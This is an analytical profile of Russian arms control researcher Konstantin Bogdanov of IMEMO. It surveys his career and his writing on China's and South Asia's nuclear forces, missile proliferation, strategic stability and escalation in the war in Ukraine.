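# Konstantin Bogdanov's path from Russian military journalism to arms control research

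## Who is Konstantin Bogdanov, and how did he come to arms control research?

Konstantin Vadimovich Bogdanov is a Russian researcher who writes about nuclear weapons and the agreements that limit them. He works in Moscow at the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He has a doctorate in engineering. He is also said to have been a defence journalist for outlets such as RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, and Lenta.ru, a Moscow news site, but there is little evidence for this.

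### IMEMO and its Center for International Security

IMEMO is a state-funded institute that studies foreign economies and international politics. It does much of what a Washington think tank does, but its staff hold academic ranks and write for academic journals. In Soviet times it worked to five-year research plans. *«Золотой век» в формате застоя* (roughly, "A 'golden age' in the form of stagnation"), a chapter on the institute's life in the 1970s, describes how staff prepared them. They chose the main directions, wrote a programme for each, and then debated the draft in the institute's sectors and departments, in its academic council and at an enlarged meeting of the directorate. The Communist Party's Central Committee, the Soviet government and the Academy's presidium could all make changes. IMEMO no longer has five-year plans, but it still groups its researchers into sectors, which helps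 explain Bogdanov's job titles.

His sector is part of the Center for International Security, the IMEMO department that works on arms control and military policy. Alexey Arbatov, who began at IMEMO as an ordinary researcher, heads the center. According to *Aleksey Arbatov*, a profile from the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign policy organisation, Arbatov served in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, from 1994 to 2003 and was deputy chairman of its defence committee. He has also worked with foreign colleagues on projects about strategic weapons and compliance with arms control treaties.

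The Center's researchers write for specialists and also speak to the general public. Every year the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, publishes a survey of armaments and disarmament. IMEMO brings out a Russian edition and adds a volume of chapters by Russian specialists, the IMEMO supplement. Bogdanov was one of the editors of IMEMO's *Russia* (2022), the supplement to the 2021 yearbook. For a foreign audience, Arbatov and Ivanov, in *Untangling the Knot of Strategic Arms Control*, warn that a new round of the nuclear and conventional arms race is gathering speed, and describe steps to avoid it. (Igor Ivanov is a former Russian foreign minister. Both men sit on the board of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.)

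Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Center, discussed American nuclear policy on the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва in November 2026. In the station's write-up, *Эксперт РАН рассказал о стремлении властей США «укрепить ядерное сдерживание»*, he says that nuclear weapons never went away and are becoming more important to military security. He adds that American experts justify shorter-range nuclear weapons as a way to halt escalation at each stage of a conflict, and deny that they are preparing for war.

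### Four terms

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, along with the information exchanges and inspections that support them. For example, the New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also required both governments to exchange data on their forces and admit each other's inspectors to their bases, so that neither had to take the other's word for how many warheads it had deployed.

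Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. For the threat to work, some of the defender's weapons must survive a surprise attack, the order to fire must reach them, and they must get past any defences the attacker has. The attacker must also believe all this beforehand. Governments put missiles in hardened silos, on trucks and in submarines so that some would survive an attack. Missile defence worries arms control specialists because a system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left to a country that had already been hit. It would therefore be most useful to whoever struck first.

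Strategic stability is a state of relations in which neither nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. Putting several warheads on each missile can undermine it, as a simplified example shows. Two countries have 100 missiles each, all in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires its whole force can destroy only 50 silos, leaving itself with no missiles and its victim with 50. If every missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles carry the 200 needed to destroy all 100 enemy silos, and the attacker still has 80 missiles in reserve. The two countries' forces are still equal, but each now has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too. Real arsenals also include submarines and mobile launchers, which are much harder to find, so the advantage of striking first is less stark.

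Stability therefore depends on both the kinds and the number of weapons the two countries have. The United States and the Soviet Union set out their understanding of the term in a 1990 joint statement. *Strategic Stability* (Bogdanov, 2022) examines where that understanding no longer applies.

The nuclear threshold is the point in a conflict at which a state would use nuclear weapons. Nobody outside that state's government knows exactly where it lies, and quite possibly nobody inside does either, but published doctrine gives some indication. Russia's 2020 statement of nuclear deterrence policy allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The 2024 revision lowered the threshold, at least on paper, to a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity.

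### The engineering degree

RIAC's *Expert search*, the council's list of experts, gives Bogdanov's degree as a "Ph.D. in Technical Science", while *Konstantin V. Bogdanov*, his author page at the Moscow foreign policy journal Russia in Global Affairs, gives it as a PhD in Engineering. These are almost certainly two translations of one degree. He is probably a candidate of technical sciences, because "PhD" is the usual English translation of the Russian candidate's degree, which ranks below doctor of sciences. Neither profile gives the university, the year or the subject of his dissertation, so it is unclear whether it concerned weapons.

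Bogdanov's engineering background is unusual for the field. RIAC lists some thirty other experts whose surnames begin with B. Many are historians, political scientists and economists, and none has a technical degree. The route his colleague Vasily Klimov took seems more typical of the Center. IMEMO's *Vasily Klimov* lists a first degree from a history faculty, a master's in world politics and a candidate's degree in political science, with a dissertation on American missile defence policy. Without knowing the topic of Bogdanov's dissertation, we can only guess whether his engineering training led to his interest in weapons.

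### The journalism

A Konstantin Bogdanov wrote about the Russian military for the press. One of his columns ran in *Nezavisimoye Voyennoye Obozreniye*, the weekly military supplement of the Moscow newspaper *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*. *Difficult Course to a Grand Fleet*, a post on the English-language blog Russian Defense Policy, summarises it. The column was about Russia's plan to rebuild its navy by spending 4.7 trillion rubles on ships under its ten-year armament programme, roughly $150 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Despite this budget, Bogdanov was pessimistic, and he foresaw technical problems, plainly impractical schemes, and failures of organisation and finance.

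His first example was aircraft carriers. The United Shipbuilding Corporation, the state company that controls most of the country's large shipyards, kept insisting that the navy would get new ones, with nuclear-powered destroyers to escort them. But its main customer did not want these ships, and the defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, had coldly rejected the idea.

The column almost certainly dates from 2011 or 2012, because the armament programme began in 2011 and Serdyukov lost his post in November 2012. The blog files its summary of the column under Project 955, the Russian designation for a class of submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles, which connects the columnist at least loosely to the researcher's subject.

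The columnist and the researcher are probably the same man, though nothing here proves it. They share a name and an interest in Russian military hardware, and the researcher is reputed to be a former defence journalist. But Konstantin Bogdanov is a common name. The blog gives neither an employer for its columnist nor a patronymic, the middle name from the father's that helps distinguish Russians with the same name. Neither RIAC nor Russia in Global Affairs mentions journalism in its profile of the researcher. An author page with the full name Konstantin Vadimovich, or a mention of newspaper work in an IMEMO biography, would settle the question.

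The evidence that Bogdanov worked for RIA Novosti and Lenta.ru is weaker. A column in a different newspaper doesn't show that he worked for either outlet, even if he is the Bogdanov who wrote it. His dates, position and subjects at both outlets remain unconfirmed.

### The move to IMEMO

The evidence is much better by 2022. The journal article *Мировое ракетное распространение* ("World missile proliferation"; Bogdanov and Stefanovich, 2022) gives Bogdanov's full name, his affiliation with IMEMO, and his ORCID, a number that uniquely identifies a researcher. The same ORCID appears on the Russia in Global Affairs page, so the co-author of the missile article and the head of sector are certainly the same person.

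He had probably been at the institute for some time by then. The IMEMO supplement that lists him as an editor also came out in 2022, and an institute is unlikely to entrust its yearbook to a newcomer, but this doesn't establish when he arrived. If he did write the navy column, it appeared about ten years before these publications, and he could have changed careers at almost any point in between.

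His job titles since then suggest a promotion. Bogdanov's article on strategic stability is in a 2022 journal issue but went online in March 2023. Its English author note lists him as a senior research fellow at the Center for International Security, and its Russian note places him in the sector of military-political analysis and research projects. RIAC also lists him as a senior research fellow, while Russia in Global Affairs lists him as head of the Strategic Analysis and Forecast Sector, but neither gives a date. Head of a sector is the more senior job, so he was most likely a senior research fellow until at least 2022 and took over the sector afterwards.

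Bogdanov seems to have changed sectors as well as rank. Klimov's IMEMO profile dates from April 2023 or later, since it mentions his dissertation defence that month, and it still lists him in the sector of military-political analysis. So IMEMO had not simply renamed that sector by the time Bogdanov's article came out. It could have done so later, in which case Bogdanov stayed in the same sector and became its head. It is unconfirmed whether he still holds the post at the end of 2026.

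## What has he studied at IMEMO, and with whom?

Bogdanov has written alone about China's nuclear forces, and with IMEMO colleagues about India and Pakistan, the spread of missiles, and the war in Ukraine. In the nuclear studies, he compares what a government says about its weapons with the weapons it builds.

### China's nuclear forces

China says it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, but it has never published the size of its arsenal. In *The Nuclear Forces and Nuclear Strategy of the People's Republic of China*, Bogdanov (2018) looked at how much the country's forces had changed since the 1990s and what that meant for arms control.

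He reports that the retaliation policy is China's official position, but considers the focus of China's strategy unclear. He writes that China is deploying improved solid-fuel missiles, which need no fuelling before launch, on mobile launchers and submarines. These missiles have a good chance of surviving a first strike, which fits the official policy. They would equally suit a country trying to catch up with the United States and Russia, and Bogdanov mentions assessments that China may be seeking parity with them.

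He ranks China third among nuclear powers, based on what he calls a "pragmatic assessment" of the size and variety of its arsenal. The ranking wasn't obvious in 2018, when SIPRI estimated that France had about 300 warheads and China about 280. But China had the more varied arsenal, since France had given up its land-based missiles in the 1990s. Bogdanov also points out that China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that kept expanding its arsenal after the Cold War.

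Any such estimate depends on guesswork, because outsiders can count launchers much more easily than warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, regularly publish estimates of nuclear arsenals. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, they count 300 launchers for the DF-26, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and assume that about a third have a nuclear role, which gives 100 warheads. For the DF-31B, they count 320 launchers but only 150 warheads, because they think China has made about half of the warheads it will eventually need for that missile. These two judgments account for 250 of the 620 warheads in their total.

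That total is about twice France's arsenal, so China now ranks third by number of warheads alone. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) had estimated about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*. SIPRI bases its tables on the same researchers' work, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. Most of the warheads are probably in storage, with perhaps 34 on missiles in January 2026. This fits a policy of retaliation better than plans for a surprise attack.

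China's nuclear arsenal is likely to keep growing. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* (May 2026) reports a projection of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also summarises an essay by Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear policy, who thinks the main motive for the buildup was a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. Zhao adds that many senior Chinese officials and experts don't know the government's nuclear strategy, so Bogdanov's caution about the purpose of the buildup still looks right.

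China has accepted almost no limits under international arms control agreements apart from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bogdanov proposed pilot talks between China, Russia and the United States on precision-guided hypersonic weapons, especially boost-glide systems, in which a rocket releases a glider that manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. China's usual objection to three-way talks is that its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones, as his IMEMO colleague Savelyev (2020) explains in *China and Nuclear Arms Control*. A new type of weapon was a sensible place to start because it might have avoided that problem, but no such negotiations have followed.

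### India and Pakistan

Bogdanov wrote his study of India and Pakistan with Alexey Kupriyanov, an IMEMO specialist on India and the Indo-Pacific. It appeared in the supplement that IMEMO published in 2020, so Bogdanov was working with the institute by then. He and Kupriyanov ask how each country's strategic culture, its inherited way of thinking about war and security, affects its nuclear plans. For India, they use the published doctrine and two decades of ministers' remarks about it. Pakistan has published no doctrine, so they reconstruct one from statements by its officers and politicians and from a few articles. They then compare each country's doctrine with the missiles it is developing.

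India wants to deter Pakistan and China and to look like a responsible great power. It promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but in 2003 it said it might use them in response to a nuclear attack on its forces "anywhere". India could therefore retaliate massively if Pakistan used even a small nuclear weapon against Indian troops on Pakistani soil. Several Indian ministers and advisers have since hinted that the no-first-use promise might change, though it remains official policy.

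Pakistan has weaker conventional forces than India and reserves the right to strike first. Bogdanov and Kupriyanov draw on statements by Pakistani officials, particularly General Khalid Kidwai, to list four situations in which it might do so: if India seized a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or caused widespread political unrest.

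The Indian army looked for a way to fight below this nuclear threshold. Under a plan known as Cold Start, armoured units near the border would attack within two or three days of an order and win a quick, limited victory. Pakistan responded with short-range nuclear missiles for use against the advancing troops. One of these missiles, the Nasr, has a range of 60–70 kilometres. Such weapons might discourage an invasion, but they could also lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons earlier in a war. India has been developing the means to destroy many of Pakistan's missiles on the ground with conventional precision weapons and then intercept the rest. That would give Pakistan a reason to fire its missiles before it lost them.

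Each country can also misread the other. Pakistan's Babur and Ra'ad cruise missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so an Indian commander who saw crews preparing one couldn't be sure which it carried and might attack it in error. India may put several warheads on a missile with China in mind, while Pakistan assumes it is the target.

Bogdanov and Kupriyanov conclude that new weapons have been lowering the nuclear threshold in both India and Pakistan, whatever the two governments intend. They found no sign in public sources that either country knows how to stop a nuclear exchange once it starts, beyond hoping that other governments will intervene. A 1988 agreement between the two countries forbids attacks on nuclear power plants, research reactors and similar sites, but doesn't cover warhead stores or missile bases.

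Bogdanov and Kupriyanov's argument about weapons is stronger than their argument about Pakistan's intentions. A country that relies on the threat of first use has a strong reason to make its threshold sound low, and they acknowledge that Pakistan deliberately keeps its real limits vague. They also leave aside whether a few small nuclear strikes would stop an armoured advance, although they cite specialists who doubt it. In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days without using nuclear weapons. But India didn't invade, so the most dangerous part of their scenario remains untested.

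They make one historical mistake, calling the 1999 Kargil conflict the first armed conflict between two nuclear states. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, when both countries already had nuclear weapons.

### The spread of missiles

In a 2022 article, Bogdanov and Dmitry Stefanovich, his colleague at the Center for International Security, ask why missiles are spreading and whether international controls can still slow this down. They draw on evidence from past wars, arms sales and the technical development of missiles. Stefanovich had already written about missile exports and long-range precision weapons.

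In the 1980s the main concern was the Scud, a Soviet ballistic missile that several countries copied and modified. It was so inaccurate that it had little military use without a nuclear or chemical warhead. During the Iran–Iraq War both sides fired missiles at cities but gained little. Controlling missiles therefore seemed to be part of controlling weapons of mass destruction.

Better guidance has changed this. Iranian ballistic missiles accurately hit the Ain al-Asad air base in Iraq in January 2020, and the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, have attacked Saudi oil refineries with cruise missiles. Regional powers can now threaten serious damage with conventional warheads alone. Bogdanov and Stefanovich consider this a risky form of deterrence because governments are more willing to use conventional missiles than nuclear ones.

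Two international arrangements deal directly with missiles, and both are voluntary:

- **The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)** dates from 1987 and has 35 members, which coordinate their export rules. They are supposed to refuse almost all sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. They can sell many components and less capable systems, but must examine each case carefully.
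- **The Hague Code of Conduct** dates from 2002. Its members notify one another before launching ballistic missiles or space rockets, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. It doesn't restrict what they may build or sell.

Bogdanov and Stefanovich think the MTCR and the Hague Code are still useful, particularly for technical discussion. Their main criticism is that governments designed both around weapons of mass destruction. The MTCR's 500-kilogram payload limit, for instance, reflects the likely weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead, but an accurate conventional missile can do great damage with a much lighter payload. China and Israel remain outside the MTCR, and some members of the Hague Code don't fully keep their promises.

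Suppliers also make exceptions for friendly countries. Britain agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen cruise missile in the 1990s, which led to a dispute over how to calculate its range. The United States later sold cruise missiles to Poland and Finland. The authors expected Australia to receive American Tomahawks as well, and Washington approved that sale in 2023. Countries that can't buy such weapons have an incentive to build their own. Iran, cut off from modern combat aircraft in the early 1990s, developed a large missile industry partly to keep up with neighbours armed by the West.

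The authors don't expect a strict global treaty with intrusive inspections, because sellers, buyers and countries shut out of the market would not gain from one. They instead propose "soft arms control" through simple limits, some of which a country could adopt alone. Governments could exchange data on how many long-range precision missiles they have and where they deploy them. Governments could also spend less time discussing technical specifications and more time discussing the threats they perceive and the situations in which missile use might get out of control. The authors cite the discussions of nuclear doctrine among the five permanent members of the Security Council as a precedent.

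Although soft measures are easier to agree on, they are also easier to abandon. The article's example of unilateral restraint was Russia's offer not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in certain regions, and in August 2025 Moscow announced that it no longer felt bound by it. The proposals also do little about suppliers, which the article describes as competing for money and influence. Talking about threats might make a buyer feel safer, but suppliers would still want to sell.

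Bogdanov's 2018 idea of talks on hypersonic weapons looks harder to carry out in light of this article. He and Stefanovich report that Russia, and apparently China, were developing some hypersonic systems for both nuclear and conventional warheads, while the United States was planning only conventional ones. So the three governments would have had to decide whether they were negotiating about nuclear weapons.

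### Editing the IMEMO supplements

IMEMO has produced its Russian edition of the SIPRI Yearbook since 1993, with Swiss government support in recent years. It also publishes the supplement in English, so foreign specialists can read its researchers' work.

Alexey Arbatov, the head of Bogdanov's department, and Sergey Oznobishchev were chief editors of the supplements published in 2021 and 2022. Oznobishchev works on Russia's relations with NATO. He was probably Bogdanov's immediate superior, because he headed the sector of military-political analysis and research projects, which Bogdanov listed as his affiliation in 2022.

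Bogdanov edited both volumes with Marianna Yevtodyeva, who had been the coordinating editor in 2020. They also coordinated work on the Russian yearbook. Yevtodyeva writes on military technology as well, and in April 2026 IMEMO announced her article on drones in the war with Iran.

The supplement IMEMO published in 2021 has no chapter by Bogdanov. It covers subjects such as the Iran nuclear agreement and China's military approach to the United States. Kupriyanov contributed a chapter on the Quad, the security dialogue between the United States, India, Japan and Australia.

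In IMEMO's 2022 volume, Bogdanov, Oznobishchev and Andrey Zagorsky, who heads the institute's disarmament and conflict resolution department, wrote about the war in Ukraine. They trace the diplomacy before the invasion, the Russian government's stated reasons for it, and the fighting up to the summer of 2022.

The part about diplomacy is the most relevant to arms control. In December 2021 Russia proposed that NATO stop expanding and that Russia and the United States keep all their nuclear weapons on their own territory. Washington and NATO refused to rule out new members, but offered to discuss missiles, military exercises and nuclear arms control in Europe. Moscow insisted on treating its demands as a package. The three authors describe this exchange without saying whether Russia should have accepted the narrower talks.

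They take the reasons for the war almost entirely from Russian officials, use the official term "special military operation", and present the government's aims as a summary of its views. They note that those aims grew as the fighting went on, and that Russia published no overall casualty figures between late March, when it reported 1,351 dead, and mid-August, though in April it acknowledged one dead and 27 missing from the sunken cruiser Moskva. They mention Bucha only as a suburb that Russian troops occupied, and leave out the killing of civilians there. Since March 2022 Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the state considers false information about the army, so the chapter is poor evidence of what they thought about the war.

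The English text also has Russian troops taking Mariupol without resistance in February, an obvious slip, since a few paragraphs later it describes the siege of that city, which lasted until May. The authors almost certainly meant Melitopol.

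## How does he explain strategic stability?

Bogdanov's most detailed explanation of strategic stability is *Strategic Stability: Dynamics and Factors of Transformation*, a forty-page article in the Lomonosov World Politics Journal (2022). He separates the principle of strategic stability from the methods governments use to apply it in a given period. The Cold War rule that Washington and Moscow should have equal forces was one such method. He argues that this rule stopped being enough in the 1970s, and that the approach the two governments agreed on in 1990 no longer covers the main dangers either.

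### The principle and the methods

Strategic stability is the principle that nuclear deterrence must hold in any realistic scenario. Bogdanov traces it to American debates after 1945. In 1959 Albert Wohlstetter, who had studied the vulnerability of American nuclear forces for the RAND Corporation, pointed out that fear of a disarming strike pushes a government to attack first, while fear of retaliation holds it back. The economist Thomas Schelling replied that mutual deterrence depends on how stable the balance is, and that equal numbers don't guarantee stability. By 1960, Bogdanov writes, strategists had a general idea of stability as a lasting condition in which each country can inflict unacceptable damage on the other.

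He calls this definition "non-constructive", a term from mathematics, because it describes a condition without explaining how to reach it. He also compares stability with robustness in engineering, a system's ability to keep its output within set limits when disturbed. Negotiators can't write robustness into a treaty because they need quantities they can count and check, such as launchers and warheads. Bogdanov calls these working versions of the principle "applied representations". Governments choose one to deal with the most dangerous trend of the time, and have to revise it when politics, technology or military doctrine changes.

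His claim that the principle stays the same is mostly a matter of definition. The principle is so general that he can blame any failure on an outdated method, and a lot depends on which scenarios count as realistic. By his own account, the standard has also changed, from "unacceptable damage" to mutual assured destruction as arsenals grew, and then to a smaller "deterrent damage" after deep cuts. His claim that particular methods stop working is easier to check.

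### How multiple warheads undermined parity

In the late 1960s the method was parity, or roughly equal numbers of strategic weapons. It worked because most missiles then carried one warhead and were not very accurate, so neither country could hope to destroy the other's force. Neither could rely on missile defence, since a 1964 Pentagon study found that an attacker could offset new defences for about a third of their cost.

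Parity was also convenient. Each government could count the other's launchers by satellite, without inspections that neither would yet have accepted. Equal limits gave the two countries equal status, which made treaties easier to sell at home. Bogdanov stresses that this combination was a one-off and that arms control does not require equal numbers.

Then both countries began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile, which favoured whoever struck first, even between equal forces. In Bogdanov's example, every missile carries three warheads, so an attacker that aims two at each silo needs two-thirds of its force to destroy all the enemy's missiles. With *n* warheads per missile, the share is 2/*n*. A missile with three warheads is also a tempting target, because the attacker uses two warheads to destroy three.

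Better guidance made this worse. Bogdanov cites a standard formula in which a warhead's ability to destroy a hardened target rises with its explosive yield to the power of 2/3 and falls with the square of its typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance makes a warhead four times as effective. Designers would have to increase the yield eightfold to get the same improvement from yield alone.

Bogdanov is right that parity was no longer enough, even though a real attack would have been much harder than this arithmetic suggests. He notes that some missiles would fail, that the attacker would have to time hundreds of explosions precisely, and that one warhead's blast could destroy the next. But a government that feared such an attack still had a reason to launch its missiles on warning, before it lost them, and a false alarm could then have started a war.

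Bogdanov's account of the "window of vulnerability" shows how fears could go beyond the evidence. In 1976 a group of outside analysts known as Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, reviewed the CIA's intelligence on Soviet forces and concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. In the scenario that followed, about 300 heavy Soviet missiles with ten warheads each would destroy America's 1,054 missile silos, along with bomber and submarine bases. The president would be left mainly with submarines at sea, whose missiles were then too inaccurate to hit much except cities. He would have to choose between surrendering and attacking Soviet cities, knowing that American cities would be destroyed in return.

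The Soviet Union had enough warheads for the scenario, since two for each silo would take 2,108 of its 3,000, but they also had to be accurate. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, examined a Soviet defence official's papers and showed in 2008 that American analysts had considerably overestimated Soviet accuracy. This is some of the best evidence in Bogdanov's article, because it comes from Soviet records and doesn't depend on a theory of deterrence.

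Bogdanov adds that the Americans had partly read their own strategy into Soviet behaviour, and that Moscow made a similar inference. In 1983 an American commission recommended putting the new MX missile in existing silos that Washington already considered vulnerable. Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, had warned that the Russians would take this as a sign that the United States meant to fire first. Bogdanov finds the same interpretation in Soviet sources from the early 1980s.

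The 1990 joint statement was meant to repair the damage. It committed the two governments to take missile defence into account, favour weapons that could survive an attack, and put fewer warheads on each missile. On the last two points there was clear progress:

| | 1991 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average warheads per Soviet or Russian land-based intercontinental missile | 4.73 | 2.58 |
| Average warheads per American land-based intercontinental missile | 2.45 | 1 |
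| Mobile share of Soviet or Russian land-based intercontinental launchers | 23% | 58% |

By the 2/*n* rule, a force with the Soviet average of warheads per missile in 1991 could attack an equal number of silos with 42 per cent of its missiles. With the Russian average of 2021 it would need 78 per cent, and with the American average it wouldn't have enough missiles. The statement led to nothing practical on missile defence, and in 2001 the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty limiting such defences.

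### What changed after the Cold War

The main political change is that there are more nuclear powers to balance, and China is catching up with the biggest two. Bogdanov says parity is mathematically impossible among more than two roughly equal powers. Three countries could have 1,000 warheads each, but his claim holds if governments fear facing two rivals at once, as he thinks the United States does. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China combined, both can succeed only if China has none.

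Among the technical changes, he concentrates on long-range conventional weapons. Russian studies have repeatedly found that these could not disarm a nuclear power alone. Bogdanov accepts this but thinks the relevant threat is a combined attack, in which conventional weapons destroy some of the forces a country needs for retaliation and nuclear weapons destroy others. No treaty limits that combination.

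The change in doctrine does the most to weaken the 1990 approach, whose measures aim to prevent a massive strike on the other country's nuclear forces. Some strategists now discuss using one or a few nuclear weapons to end a conventional war on terms unfavorable to the enemy. Bogdanov quotes a 2014 essay by Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025. Colby recommended keeping such strikes within the region of the conflict, at least at first, and sparing the enemy's leaders, strategic forces and communications.

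In that scenario both countries' retaliatory forces survive intact, as intended in the 1990 statement, but one of them has used nuclear weapons. Bogdanov suggests that secure forces make a government more willing to consider limited nuclear use, because it has less to fear from a small exchange if it trusts its arsenal to survive. Western strategists have long discussed a similar problem, the stability–instability paradox, in which safety from all-out war makes smaller wars easier to start.

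He proposes a set of separate agreements, some binding and some voluntary, around a successor to New START. He would restrict where countries deploy dual-capable weapons and ban some long-range types. He would also reopen talks on missile defence, because even a thin system might stop a single warhead. An attacker would then have to fire several to be sure that one got through, and might decide that this was too dangerous.

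Bogdanov suggested that if no successor treaty was possible, Russia and the United States could each promise not to be the first to exceed New START's limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to those limits for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026 if Washington did the same. His offer resembles Bogdanov's proposal, though there is no sign that Bogdanov influenced it. Bogdanov admits that none of the arms limits he proposes would do much about limited nuclear use, since nobody knows whether governments could control escalation once it began.

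### The paradox in American policy

Three years later he applied the same framework to the United States in *On the Particular Paradox of U.S. Post-Cold War Nuclear Policy*, published in issue 11 of the Moscow journal *USA & Canada: Economics, Politics, Culture* (2025). He argues that America cut its arsenal drastically and gave nuclear weapons a smaller role in its strategy, yet its threshold for using them fell. According to the article's author note, he holds a candidate's degree and by then headed his sector.

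The abstract attributes the fall to three interacting causes: changes in the world order and in alliances, new views on how to fight wars, and new weapons. His 2022 article explains how they could reinforce one another. After the Cold War, an all-out nuclear exchange seemed less likely, and specialists paid more attention to regional conflicts that might turn nuclear. Limited nuclear strikes had been in American operational plans since the late 1980s, but the huge arsenals of the time overshadowed them. After those arsenals were cut, limited strikes became more prominent.

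New weapons then made these plans look more practical. By the formula above, a warhead that lands twice as close to its target needs an eighth of the yield. It would therefore kill fewer people nearby, and a president might be readier to use it. One of Bogdanov's examples is the W76-2, a submarine missile warhead with a yield of about 8 kilotons, roughly half that of the Hiroshima bomb. In an article for RIAC, he reported that the submarine USS Tennessee first carried it on patrol in late 2019.

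The cuts and the new warheads are well documented, but the lower threshold for nuclear use is an inference, because no American president has faced the decision in these circumstances. The Pentagon argued the opposite in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, claiming that low-yield weapons would raise the threshold by convincing Russia that it could gain nothing from a limited strike of its own. Both arguments rest on guesses about what leaders would do in a crisis. Bogdanov has good evidence that American strategists wanted more usable weapons and got some, but this shows only that limited use became easier to plan.

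### Savelyev's narrower concept

Savelyev (2023), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense*, applies strategic stability only to relations between Russia and the United States. He thinks that two countries can build their relations on it only if they are not allies and have roughly equal strategic forces, so that each can count on retaliating even after a surprise attack. He excludes Russia and China because adopting the concept would mean admitting that they might one day fight a nuclear war against each other. He also excludes the United States and China, because Washington would have to accept Beijing as a strategic equal, and Beijing would have to accept that it might count as a nuclear aggressor. He allows that the concept could apply to India and Pakistan, but only in theory.

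Bogdanov agrees with much of this. Neither man expects a useful three-way treaty, and Bogdanov would prefer the United States to negotiate separately with Russia and China, an idea he takes from Arbatov. He also cites Arbatov's view that Russia and China do not deter each other, although they have the weapons to do so. Both men complain that the usual approach neglects shorter-range nuclear weapons.

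Bogdanov and Savelyev differ over countries with unequal forces. Suppose a few Chinese missiles would survive any American attack. Bogdanov could call the relationship stable, because retaliation is assured and he treats equality as a Cold War method. Savelyev could not, because he makes equality a condition of stability. But Savelyev also argues that a small arsenal can deter a much stronger country, so the two could agree on all the facts of this case and disagree only about whether to call it stable.

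The choice of words could still affect negotiations, because Bogdanov's version of strategic stability would give Washington and Beijing something to discuss before China reaches parity. But he also reports that Chinese experts consider the concept inapplicable to such unequal forces, which supports Savelyev's view of what Beijing would accept.

They disagree more substantially about surprise attack. Savelyev considers a sudden massive strike completely implausible. The victim would notice the preparations, send its submarines to sea and disperse its bombers, and no attacker could be sure of stopping every warhead fired in reply. This is a strong objection to the window of vulnerability, but a weaker one to Bogdanov's main worry that a frightened government might fire first in a crisis. Missiles in silos can't disperse, and an enemy might mistake the movement of submarines and bombers for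 preparations to attack.

Savelyev's view of surprise attack also leads him to reject the idea that missile defence is destabilising. He thinks it makes a first strike less attractive to both sides when a strong nuclear power faces a weak one. Bogdanov accepts that defences can help against small attacks, but still wants limits on systems that could threaten a major power's ability to retaliate. Savelyev relies instead on what he calls "self-deterrence", a leader's fear of the political, legal and other consequences of using nuclear weapons, even against an enemy that can't hit back. He suggests this restrained the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, but acknowledges he has no direct evidence for it.

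## What does he say about new weapons, nuclear use and artificial intelligence?

In *Do Not Invite Disaster* (2025), a five-page essay for Russia in Global Affairs, Bogdanov turns from the theory of strategic stability to the war in Ukraine. He argues that powerful conventional weapons are pushing wars towards the nuclear threshold, and that people who trust in deterrence underestimate the risk. The Russian version came out earlier that year as *Не здороваться через порог*, roughly "Don't greet people across the threshold". Russians consider it bad luck to shake hands over a doorstep, and *порог* means both a doorstep and the nuclear threshold.

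### Conventional weapons near the threshold

Long-range precision weapons can now destroy some targets that once required nuclear weapons, such as a command centre or an arms factory far behind the front. Bogdanov thinks this encourages escalation. He adds that a government under attack can't be sure whether an incoming dual-capable missile carries a nuclear warhead, so it might respond to a conventional strike as if it were nuclear.

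His main example is from November 2024, after Ukraine's allies let it fire the ATACMS, an American ballistic missile, and the Storm Shadow, a Franco-British cruise missile, into Russia. ATACMS missiles hit an ammunition depot in the Bryansk region on 19 November, and Storm Shadows struck a command centre in the Kursk region soon afterwards. On 21 November Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at the Yuzhmash defence plant in Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but this one was conventional. Bogdanov takes the speed and sharpness of Russia's response as a sign of how sensitive the issue was in Moscow.

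The example only partly supports his point about mistaken identity. Neither the ATACMS nor the Storm Shadow has a nuclear version, so Russia had no reason to take them for nuclear missiles. The Oreshnik was ambiguous, but Russia warned the United States shortly before the launch through a nuclear risk reduction channel. Such warnings are easy to give and remove much of the ambiguity, as long as the other government believes them.

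Bogdanov also remarks, with some sarcasm, that Ukraine had been firing both missiles since 2023 at Crimea and the other regions Russia claims to have annexed, so only people using a Western map could say they were reaching Russia for the first time. But Moscow, which calls those regions Russian, hadn't answered the earlier strikes with anything like the Oreshnik. In practice it seems to have cared about the internationally recognised border too.

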